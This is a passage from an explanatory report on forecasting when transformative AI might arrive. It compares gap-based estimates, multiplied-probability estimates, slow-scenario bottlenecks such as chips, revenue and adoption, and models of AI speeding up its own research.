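| Several connected projects | 1.4 (0.5) | 1.2 (0.5) | 2 (0.7) |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5) | 0.4 (0.1) | 2.4 (0.5) |
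| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1) | 6 (1) | 13.5 (4.5) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1) | 3 (0.5) | 14.7 (2) |
| Sum | 42.5 (6.3) | 32.6 (4.1) | 74.6 (13.5) |

Developers can work on several gaps at once even though the milestones are defined in sequence, so each figure has to cover only the time still needed after the previous milestone is reached. Jurkovic, for example, thought learning to work without feedback would take 12 to 24 months by itself. He expected an AI that could already handle very long projects to have covered about half of that, and his final median was three months.

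An earliest date depends on the numbers in brackets, each of which has a 10% chance of being long enough to close its gap. If the gaps are all easy or hard together, the sum of these numbers also has a 10% chance of being long enough to close them all. If the gaps are unrelated, the chance is far smaller. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed something between these two cases. On their figures, a superhuman coder within four to six months of saturation would be very surprising but not impossible, even before allowing for the help that AI gives to AI research.

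The full model allows for that help, and it also subtracts a little time because companies have better models internally than they release. In April 2025, Lifland's median from the model was December 2028, with a 10% chance by December 2025. Corrections the next month pushed his median back 15 months, to March 2030, but the 10% date only two months, to February 2026. Most of the changes concerned diminishing returns to research and the future growth of staff and computing power, which hardly matter if the coder arrives within a year. In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a bug that had exaggerated AI's help with research along the way and affected the median by about nine months. By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project was using other methods, and Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted.

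FutureSearch accepted the list of gaps and roughly agreed about RE-Bench, but its overall median was 2033, against 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explains that the forecasters disagreed most about working without feedback. He found it hard to see how training an AI to do a project that takes a person six months could take much less than six months, because people would need that long to produce examples or check the results.

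An earliest date needs this kind of reason, because it sets a minimum time that no budget can shorten. But it holds only if the AI has to practice on whole six-month projects. Lifland's intuition was that an AI that had mastered long projects with clear feedback would not find it very hard to move on to vague ones, because long projects contain many vague parts. If he is right, the six-month minimum no longer applies.

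Other critics said that the method makes the gaps look too small. Developers train their models to do well on whatever they can measure, so skills that nobody can measure probably improve more slowly than benchmark scores suggest. People who expect the same scores can still disagree about what those scores show. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress toward human-level AI. The critics' objection is serious for a median date but matters less for an earliest date, because underestimating the gaps makes the date too early, which is the safer error.

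### Multiplying probabilities

A forecaster can also fix the date and ask how likely it is that every step will be finished by then. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, an event close to Newman's. They gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

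| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by delays that AI causes | 90% | 0.67% |
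| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

If the earliest plausible date is when the chance of transformative AGI having arrived reaches 10%, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate puts that date after 2043, at least 15 years later than Newman's. They thought transformative AGI was possible, and substantially more likely after 2043.

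The final probability is low in large part because the list is long. After three steps the product is 3.8%. None of the remaining seven steps has a probability below 46%, and five are at 70% or higher, yet together they make the answer nearly ten times smaller. A forecaster who gave each of the ten steps an 80% chance would get 11%, compared with 33% if there were only five steps.

Correcting even the most pessimistic number leaves the final answer below 1%. The 16% for running cost rests on an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure. Sanders said he could easily be persuaded to go somewhat lower, and that a figure 10 to 100 times smaller would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. That would raise the final answer from 0.4% to between 0.65% and 0.9%.

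Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities was almost bound to give a low answer, and asked whether their framework was fair. Yudkowsky had already named this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. One defender of the method replied that Yudkowsky had based the label on two examples, and that businesses use the same arithmetic with decent results to predict how many website visitors will become customers.

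#### Correlated steps

Some readers objected that the steps are correlated, since whatever makes AI cheap to run would also make companies want to build more chips. If two steps each have a 50% chance and are unrelated, both happen 25% of the time, but if they always happen together the figure is 50%. The authors answered that their probabilities were conditional, and multiplying conditional probabilities is always valid:

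P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

They said their estimate for chips and power would have been far below 46% if they had not assumed the earlier steps succeeded.

This answers the objection in principle, but people are bad at imagining a world in which several unlikely things have already happened. The 30% chance of derailment by war depended heavily on the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A critic pointed out that Taiwan would probably matter much less if the world had massively expanded chip production. Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that the estimate might rely too much on where chip factories are today.

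#### Trade-offs and missing routes

Multiplying the probabilities of each step also gives too low an estimate when success in one step can make up for failure in another. One critic compared the estimate to adding five random numbers, each as likely to be above average as below. The total has an even chance of being above average, but the chance that all five numbers are above average is only 1/32, or about 3%. Similarly, better algorithms reduce the number of chips that AGI needs, and a more capable AI can work with less dexterous robots.

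The authors replied that the 16% for running cost already covered a wide range of computing requirements, including some far below the brain's. Sanders didn't think existing robots would be good enough for most human jobs, even with human-level AI controlling them. He argued that many people would operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly anybody employs them to do it. This is reasonable evidence that today's robots are inadequate, but weaker evidence about robots that highly capable AI has spent years improving.

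The list also includes five events that could derail progress toward AGI but none that could put it back on track. The critic who raised the point about Taiwan suggested three: an international race, an expensive superintelligence that makes key scientific discoveries, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. He gave each a 5% chance of bringing about AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss that deadline. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, which raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, the estimate would be above 3%. Sanders agreed that the paper had not explicitly assigned these scenarios any probability and said that doing so was very reasonable. The 5% figures are guesses, but an estimate as low as 0.4% is reliable only if somebody has ruled out nearly every other route to AGI by 2043.

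#### Failures counted twice

A problem that has already lowered one probability shouldn't lower another. The paper used the slow progress of self-driving cars as evidence both that algorithms were inadequate and that AI might learn some jobs slowly. A critic noted that the paper also described self-driving cars as having far too little computing power, and that either poor algorithms or weak computers would explain the slow progress without a separate problem of learning speed.

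The derailments raise a similar question. The paper gives them a combined 62% chance of stopping AGI even if the first five steps succeed. But by its estimates those steps would probably succeed only just before 2043, if at all, which leaves little time for anything to go wrong afterward. Sanders explained that a derailment would happen earlier, in a world that was otherwise on course. The critic thought this was inconsistent with the paper, which sometimes assumed that AGI already existed when a derailment happened, as in its discussion of engineered pandemics.

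### Tests for a necessary step

Before putting a step on the list, a forecaster should ask whether the event could happen without it. Newman's list included continuous learning, but he also thought that an AI with one or two lasting weaknesses might compensate with speed, breadth of knowledge and the ability to try something a thousand times. A superhuman coder does not belong on the list for AGI, because developers might reach AGI with human programmers and weaker tools. The earliest date for a superhuman coder is therefore not automatically an earliest date for AGI. When there are several routes, the forecaster should estimate the least time for each and use the shortest.

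She should then ask how much of the time would remain if money were unlimited and everybody worked in parallel. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that AI would need years to learn jobs that depend on slow feedback from the real world, such as teaching children to swim or running a company. Critics replied that thousands of copies can practice at once, and that developers can give what one copy learns to all the others. Parallel practice removes most of the wait when feedback comes within an hour, but much less when it takes two years to find out whether a decision was right. The earliest date should include only the part of the wait that parallel practice can't remove.

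Finally, the step has to be necessary for the event itself, not just for its wide deployment. An AI company that wants an automated researcher doesn't need cheap robots or a massive expansion of the world's chip and power supply, and it would pay more than $25 an hour. If a forecaster removes those three steps from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list and keeps the other seven probabilities the same, the product rises from 0.4% to 9%.

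## The slow scenario: finding what would hold progress back

A forecaster builds a slow scenario by listing the bottlenecks that could hold AI back and estimating how long each could last. An earliest date still holds if the forecaster forgets a step, but forgetting a bottleneck makes the slow scenario too fast, so transformative AI could arrive after the supposed latest date. The forecaster also has to distinguish bottlenecks that delay the capability itself, such as a shortage of chips for training, from those that delay only deployment, such as a hospital's approval process.

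### Newman's scenario to 2035

The slow scenario in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* begins with a shortage of data. Between 2018 and 2023, developers improved their models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text. Newman supposed that good text would run short and that developers would find it hard to justify the cost of larger models. New models would improve on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 improved on GPT-3. The shortage is fairly likely, since Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that, sometime between 2026 and 2032, developers will use up the high-quality public text written by people. It is less clear whether AI-generated text can replace it.

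In this scenario, reasoning models keep improving, but only at self-contained tasks with clear right answers. Problems that take people more than a few hours remain difficult, because an AI has to choose among a vast number of possible steps and nobody knows how to train the judgment this takes. Agents, AI systems that pursue a goal on their own for a long time, get distracted, fall for scams and revise their plans badly. Well past 2030, pundits are still announcing the "Year of the Agent". Overcoming these weaknesses takes breakthroughs as important as reasoning models or the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), and researchers make such a breakthrough only every few years.

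AI companies use their own tools heavily, but AI doesn't produce the new concepts they need, and it only doubles the speed of the people looking for them. Training also gets more complicated, which uses up much of the gain. Investors may cut back for a while. Models are also little help with the latest techniques, because their training data leaves out recent research. At the end of 2024, ChatGPT's training data was 14 months out of date.

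By 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, and it has disrupted some large companies and job markets, but it hasn't transformed the world.

| Bottleneck | What it delays |
| --- | --- |
| Too little good training text | Capability |
| Progress only on tasks with checkable answers | Both: AI can't do the messy parts of a job, so employers can't hand over the whole job |
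| A major breakthrough only every few years | Capability |
| AI makes researchers only twice as fast | Capability |
| Models' knowledge is out of date | Mostly capability, by making AI less useful to AI researchers |
| Inertia, regulation and entrenched interests | Deployment |

Newman was too pessimistic about agents. In December 2025, tens of thousands of programmers found that they could leave substantial projects to a coding agent, as Wiblin recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026. The prediction that progress would be slower where answers are hard to check has held up better. On GDPval, a set of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, AI graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, where each task is meant to represent a month of work and involves thousands of disorganized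 files, the same model fully completed about 3% of the tasks. An AI managing a real café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

Wiblin could not find a measurement that shows whether the gap between tidy and messy tasks is shrinking, and several of Newman's bottlenecks depend on whether it is. If practice on checkable problems also improves an AI's judgment on messy ones, agents will become more reliable, employers will be able to hand over whole jobs, and AI will help with more of AI research. Because several of the slow scenario's six conditions depend on this gap, the scenario is more plausible than a list of six might suggest, but most of the conditions could also stop holding at about the same time.

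### How a small remainder limits the whole

Newman attributed the modest effect on productivity to Amdahl's law, a formula that the computer architect Gene Amdahl's work on parallel computing inspired. It gives the overall gain from speeding up only part of a job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 50 of them spent writing code. If AI writes the code instantly, the project still takes 50 days, so it is only twice as fast. However large s gets, the speed-up can't exceed 1 / (1 − p).

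| Share of the work accelerated (p) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Without limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

The limit is very sensitive to p when p is high. Raising p from 50% to 55% lifts the maximum speed-up from 2 to 2.2, but raising it from 90% to 95% lifts it from 10 to 20. A forecaster who believes that people will always have to do "a few percent" of AI research has only a very loose bound, because the maximum is 20 if that share is 5% and 100 if it is 1%.

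Newman's factor of two is consistent with several values of p. AI could be doing half of the work instantly, 56% of it ten times faster, or 75% of it three times faster. For the factor to stay at two until 2035 while AI gets much faster, about half of a researcher's work has to remain work that AI can't speed up. Wiblin guessed that even if Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, could produce all its code instantly, its research wouldn't necessarily go twice as fast. That guess implies that coding takes up about half of the work, which is reasonable support for Newman's number as long as AI helps only with coding. Once AI also chooses experiments or interprets results, p goes up and the factor of two no longer holds.

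Estimates of p and s are poor. People tend to do more of whatever becomes easier, so measured output can rise far more than the speed of the whole project. Anthropic says each of its employees ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier, but its research is not necessarily eight times faster. People also have trouble judging their own speed. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomized trial from 2025 in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask researchers how much AI helps them.

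The law also assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. If better thinking lets researchers run fewer experiments, the project can go faster than the law allows. The central dispute about fast scenarios is whether AI will make this possible.

### If computing power grows more slowly

Experiments take chips, so more researchers, human or AI, may not help much if the supply of chips stops growing quickly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much slower growth in computing power would delay progress in AI agents. They began by observing that between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of AI agents doubled about every seven months, and the computing power that developers used for research also grew exponentially. At OpenAI, the two grew at nearly the same rate.

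Their model has three main assumptions:

1. The time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, so Y = F(A × C), where A is the efficiency of algorithms, C is training compute and F is some function.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, and the only input is the computing power for experiments, E. The rate of improvement, dA/dt, is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.
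3. Training and experiments each keep a constant share of the research computing budget.

The second assumption leaves out researchers, so a company that added a million AI researchers but no chips would make no extra progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on existing chips. Whitfill and colleagues say that the assumption is contestable and that their model is accurate only until such a process begins.

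To see what follows, divide dA/dt by A, which gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. It is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiments get ahead of algorithms, this fraction rises and algorithms improve faster until they catch up. If experiments fall behind, the opposite happens. In the long run, A^β and E^λ must therefore grow at the same rate, so

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

With computing power growing as fast as it has been, most of this adjustment takes only months. Next, let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

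growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Under the third assumption, C and E both grow as fast as the total research budget. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Since time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

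Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Each family contains models of different sizes trained with almost the same algorithms, so if γ is constant, a plot of time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line. A single slope for both families accounted for 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after an adjustment for models trained on an inefficient mix of data and size. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer if the algorithms stay the same. This is modest support, since there were only two families and the researchers estimated many of the horizons from other benchmarks. The line also flattens somewhat at the top, which would mean that each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by less.

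#### A seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues estimated past spending from OpenAI's tax filings and data from Epoch AI. For future spending, they used OpenAI's projections up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025, and assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would keep rising as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, computing power grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterward.

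| Milestone | Delay compared with the simple trend |
| --- | --- |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them remains when it begins. Suppose a milestone was n years away on the old trend when growth fell to a fraction r of its old rate. Reaching it now takes n/r years, so the delay is n/r − n. If growth falls to a third, a milestone that was one year away is two years late, and one that was three years away is six years late. An AI always reaches a given horizon at 80% reliability later than at 50%, so a slowdown that begins before either is reached delays the 80% milestone more.

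The result depends less on human labor than one might expect. When Whitfill and colleagues added OpenAI's research staff to the equation and assumed the workforce would grow by 60% a year regardless, halving the growth of computing power reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45%. But this version doesn't model the sudden abundance of AI researchers that people who expect faster progress have in mind.

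Assuming that chips are the only constraint on research is reasonable for a slow scenario, because the aim is to find out how late AI could arrive if that were true. But the resulting dates are single estimates under one spending projection, which the paper describes as primarily illustrative, so they aren't the latest plausible dates. Even a small amount of diminishing returns would push them later. The dates also cover only capability. An agent that can complete a month-long software task in a test may still be too expensive or too unreliable for most employers.

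### Chips, electricity and money since 2025

OpenAI's planned spending on computing power has grown since Whitfill and colleagues made their projection. The company told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion, and a presentation in July raised the figure to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Mint's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*, also from July, reported about $750 billion through 2030 and attributed the increase to new agreements with cloud providers. The higher plan depends on a great deal of outside money. OpenAI expects to burn $278 billion in cash through 2030, even though it projects a tenfold rise in revenue (Shilov, 2026, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*).

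The delays could be considerably shorter if OpenAI has more research computing power than Whitfill and colleagues assumed. Suppose it has twice as much in 2030. Horizons have grown about as fast as computing power, so the horizon that year would also be about twice as long. At the old pace, that extra doubling would save seven months, but if the slowdown has stretched the doubling time to two years, it would bring every later milestone forward by two years.

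However, the totals include the cost of running models for customers, which doesn't directly improve the models. Computing power also costs more than projected. The price of a given amount had fallen by about 30% a year over the previous decade, but Wiblin reported that the cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. OpenAI will therefore spend some of its larger budget on higher prices rather than more chips.

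Prices are rising because demand has outgrown supply. Bao and Zhang (2026) report in Wallstreetcn that Nvidia's chief executive said suppliers could meet only about 70% of demand. They also report that Broadcom, which makes custom AI chips, expects land, electricity and finished data center buildings to determine when new capacity comes into use. OpenAI has contracted with Oracle for six gigawatts of data center capacity, but most of it is still in development. For comparison, all the AI chips in the world needed a little over ten gigawatts at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

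So far, these shortages have slowed growth without stopping it. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for a new generation of chips. Some suppliers are still growing very quickly. From the second to the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom doubled the computing power of the chips it shipped for Google's TPU line, Epoch AI also reported. Electricity hasn't stopped the largest sites from growing either. The record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

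These figures are hard to reconcile with a model in which time horizons can grow only as fast as computing power. Wiblin estimates that horizons have doubled every four months since mid-2024, compared with every seven months before, even though new computing power has grown more slowly worldwide than it did in 2023. The model could still be right if the leading companies have increased their research computing power much faster than the world as a whole. Otherwise, something else sped up progress, most likely the new training methods behind reasoning models. In that case, a slowdown in chips would cause less delay than Whitfill and colleagues calculated.

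#### The limit around 2030

The growth of computing power will be harder to sustain once AI developers can no longer take chips from other industries. Wiblin expects AI to take up a huge fraction of the world's chip and memory production by 2030. Until then, developers can outbid the makers of phones, computers and game consoles. Afterward, they will depend on the growth of total production, and the number of machines that print advanced chips is increasing by only 20% a year.

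Suppose AI's share of production stops rising, and better designs let each machine turn out 40% more computing power every year. Total growth is then 1.2 × 1.4, or about 1.7-fold a year, down from 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this is 57% of the earlier rate. If growth in a company's research computing power slowed in the same proportion, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double about once a year under Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions. That is still fast, so limits on chip supply alone don't make progress as slow as in Newman's scenario.

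Chip shortages delay both capability and deployment, because developers use the same chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers. A company short of chips has to choose whether to slow development or deployment, and pressure from investors could make it favor serving customers.

### Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines

Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with about a 30% chance of it happening within ten years. Remote work here means any job a person can do from home, which excludes jobs such as nursing and plumbing. His two main arguments concerned revenue and the number of chips needed to replace the workers.

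#### Revenue

Erdil considered benchmarks a poor guide because none of them measures the ability to automate remote work. He preferred to look at spending on AI. He estimated that workers worldwide earn roughly $20 trillion a year in jobs that could be done from home, so AI that did all of this work should bring in about that much revenue. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

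Erdil expected Nvidia's revenue growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after adjusting for inflation it has doubled at most twice since. Nvidia's revenue had been rising by a roughly constant number of dollars each quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was already falling. Extending that linear trend would put automation centuries away, which Erdil thought far too pessimistic. He chose a path between linear and exponential growth, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

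The choice makes an enormous difference. Take seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, and suppose that the first one takes a year:

| What happens to growth | Time for seven doublings |
| --- | --- |
| The percentage rate stays constant | 7 years |
| The rate falls by 30% with each doubling | 26 years |
| The rate halves with each doubling (a straight line) | 127 years |

Erdil acknowledged that the 30% was uncertain but argued that any reasonable slowdown would lead to long timelines. His result also depends on the initial growth rate. According to Wiblin, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualized rate of 700% in the first half of 2026 and was on course to pass $200 billion a year by December. Revenue would then have to double a little under seven times to reach $20 trillion. If the first of those doublings takes six months and growth then slows as Erdil assumed, reaching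 $20 trillion would take about 11 years, so his method can give a date in the late 2030s even with the slowdown he expected.

Revenue is a better measure of deployment than of capability. AI might be able to do a job for years before employers pay for it, in which case revenue gives too late a date for the capability. Competition could also push prices so low that AI does $20 trillion worth of work for much less, and revenue might then never reach the threshold. Both errors make the estimate later, which is safer for a latest date, provided that the underlying growth forecast is right.

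#### Enough chips to replace the workers

The second argument concerns the computing power needed to run AI. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but only about 1,000 times faster at translation, and in early 2025 they were less than ten times faster at the research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. Erdil attributed this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are easy for people are hard for computers. Human brains evolved over a very long time to be efficient at seeing, moving and coping with everyday situations, but not at long division. He expected AI's advantage in speed and cost to shrink further as it took on the remaining tasks, and concluded that automating all remote work would at first take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it.

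He then estimated when this much would exist. If chips keep improving at the present rate for 20 years and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, data centers will perform about 10^26 operations a second. If each human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, that is about ten times the computing power of everyone alive.

The 20 years can be checked against more recent data. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, the same as Erdil assumed for a brain, so the world's 15 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2026 matched 15 million brains, or one for every 530 people. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will match the whole population in about seven years, near the end of 2032. To sustain that growth, spending would have to rise by 75% a year, even if prices resume falling by 30% a year. Wiblin put the industry's investment in AI at perhaps $600 billion in 2026, and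 at that rate it would reach about $17 trillion in 2032. Erdil considered even $10 trillion an enormous amount. His later date therefore depends mostly on how fast he thinks investment can grow.

A shortage of chips delays deployment more than capability. A company could have a system that can do any remote job long before there are enough chips to run billions of copies. The first few thousand copies might go to AI research, where each is worth the most. Erdil didn't expect this to speed up progress much, because he thought AI research would still be short of real-world data and computing power for experiments until AI had automated much of the economy.

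### Why adoption may be slow even if capability is not

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument for slow change that doesn't depend on slow progress in AI research. They distinguish four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or company to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads and organizations, laws and customs adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades, as it did for electricity and computers.

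Their main example is the slow electrification of factories. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. They could learn how to do this only by trying it.

In fields where mistakes are dangerous, the delay can be long even when better software is available. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of algorithms to make decisions about people, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason for this caution is that complicated models can fail in ways that testers miss. The health software company Epic made a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the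 tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Widespread use can also be shallow. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. These figures are old, and agents have since changed the way many people use AI. Still, the gap between the figures shows why counting users exaggerates the effect on the economy.

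#### When slow deployment also slows capability

These delays in deployment could also push back the date of the first capable system if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, many abilities can develop only through use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any person. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but it took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round of driving safe before moving on to a harder one. Much of what employees know about their work isn't written down, so an AI may have to learn it separately at each company, and privacy rules may prevent one company's AI from sharing what it learns. An AI may also need to run experiments on people to discover new facts about medicine or economic policy, and society won't allow it to run those a thousand times faster.

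In these fields, slow adoption also delays capability, because developers get the data for the next version only after people have used the current one. The argument is strong for surgery, driving and management, but much weaker for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and for AI research, where AI companies can collect feedback without waiting for anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention limits on research, such as expensive hardware and researchers crowding around popular ideas, but they say their main conclusion would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. A weak model therefore does little to confirm their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people.

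Newman discusses the opposing case in *Lab vs. Life*. Factories had to reorganize around electric motors, but a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt to an organization as a new employee does. Companies or countries that ignored the usual precautions might also outcompete the careful ones, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. In reply to the second point, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition often rewards safety. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo leads, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its program.

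Newman concluded that their forecast depends on a prediction that no fast path exists to AI far more general than past technologies, and on people choosing to keep supervising it. The slow scenario is therefore conditional on a choice that people could reverse. A company can't simply decide to have more chips or electricity next month, but it can decide to let AI work unsupervised, and the more capable AI becomes, the more money it could save by doing so.

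## The fast scenario: whether AI research removes its own bottlenecks

Newman's slow and fast scenarios start from the same AI models and differ mainly in research feedback, the speeding up of AI research by AI. In the slow scenario, AI only doubles the speed of AI researchers by 2035, while in the fast one it designs and runs most of the experiments. If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, any bottleneck that research can remove will last less time than past progress suggests.

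Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea of recursive self-improvement to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". Feedback can change a forecast long before that point, because an AI that only helps researchers also brings the next model forward. Experts disagree about how much it helps. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on how far the automation of AI research could go, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* sets out the assumptions on which the participants differed.

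### Ten times the labor with the same chips

AI research uses two main inputs, labor and the computing power to run experiments. Labor is the work of choosing experiments, writing the code and interpreting the results, whether people or AI do it. AI can quickly multiply the labor but not the chips, so the fast scenario depends largely on how well extra labor can make up for a shortage of chips.

Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

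R = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is the research done per month, L is labor and C is computing power for experiments, all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight a sets how much labor matters at the start. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes. As ρ falls, each is less useful without the other, and at very negative values a lab needs them in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

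Set a to one half, multiply labor by ten and leave the chips alone. If the two substitute well, with ρ = 0.5, then

R = (0.5 × 10^0.5 + 0.5)^2 = 2.08^2 = 4.3

and research goes more than four times as fast. If they substitute badly, with ρ = −1, then

R = 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1.8

| ρ | How well labor replaces chips | Ten times the labor | A hundred times the labor | Unlimited labor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
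| 1 | Perfectly | 5.5 | 50.5 | No limit |
| 0.5 | Well | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| Near 0 | Moderately | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| −1 | Badly | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −4 | Very badly | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

At ρ = −1 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with labor as the part that AI accelerates. Extra labor can speed up research only up to a limit when ρ is below zero, but there is no limit when ρ is zero or above. Two forecasters who use different values of ρ can therefore agree that AI will soon do the work of a hundred times as many researchers and still disagree about whether research will go twice or thirty times as fast.

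This is only a single gain, and the fast scenario needs gains that build on one another. To see when they do, take the rule for algorithmic progress from the compute slowdown model and let research output R replace computing power for experiments. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, is then proportional to

R^λ / A^β

where λ measures how much extra research helps and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose that a company's chips stay the same, and that algorithms twice as efficient let it run twice as many AI researchers. For illustration, let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.4. After algorithmic efficiency has doubled ten times, the company has 1,024 times as much labor, but each further improvement is 16 times harder. With perfect substitutes, progress is now 2.6 times as fast as at the start. At ρ near 0 it is half as fast, and at ρ = −1 about a tenth as fast.

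If β is 0.2, the moderate case speeds up too, but the case with ρ = −1 still slows down. So an explosion on a fixed stock of chips is possible only if labor can replace chips fairly well and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. A growing stock of chips would help in every case, and would help most where labor replaces chips poorly.

### Greenblatt and Ruthenis on what limits research

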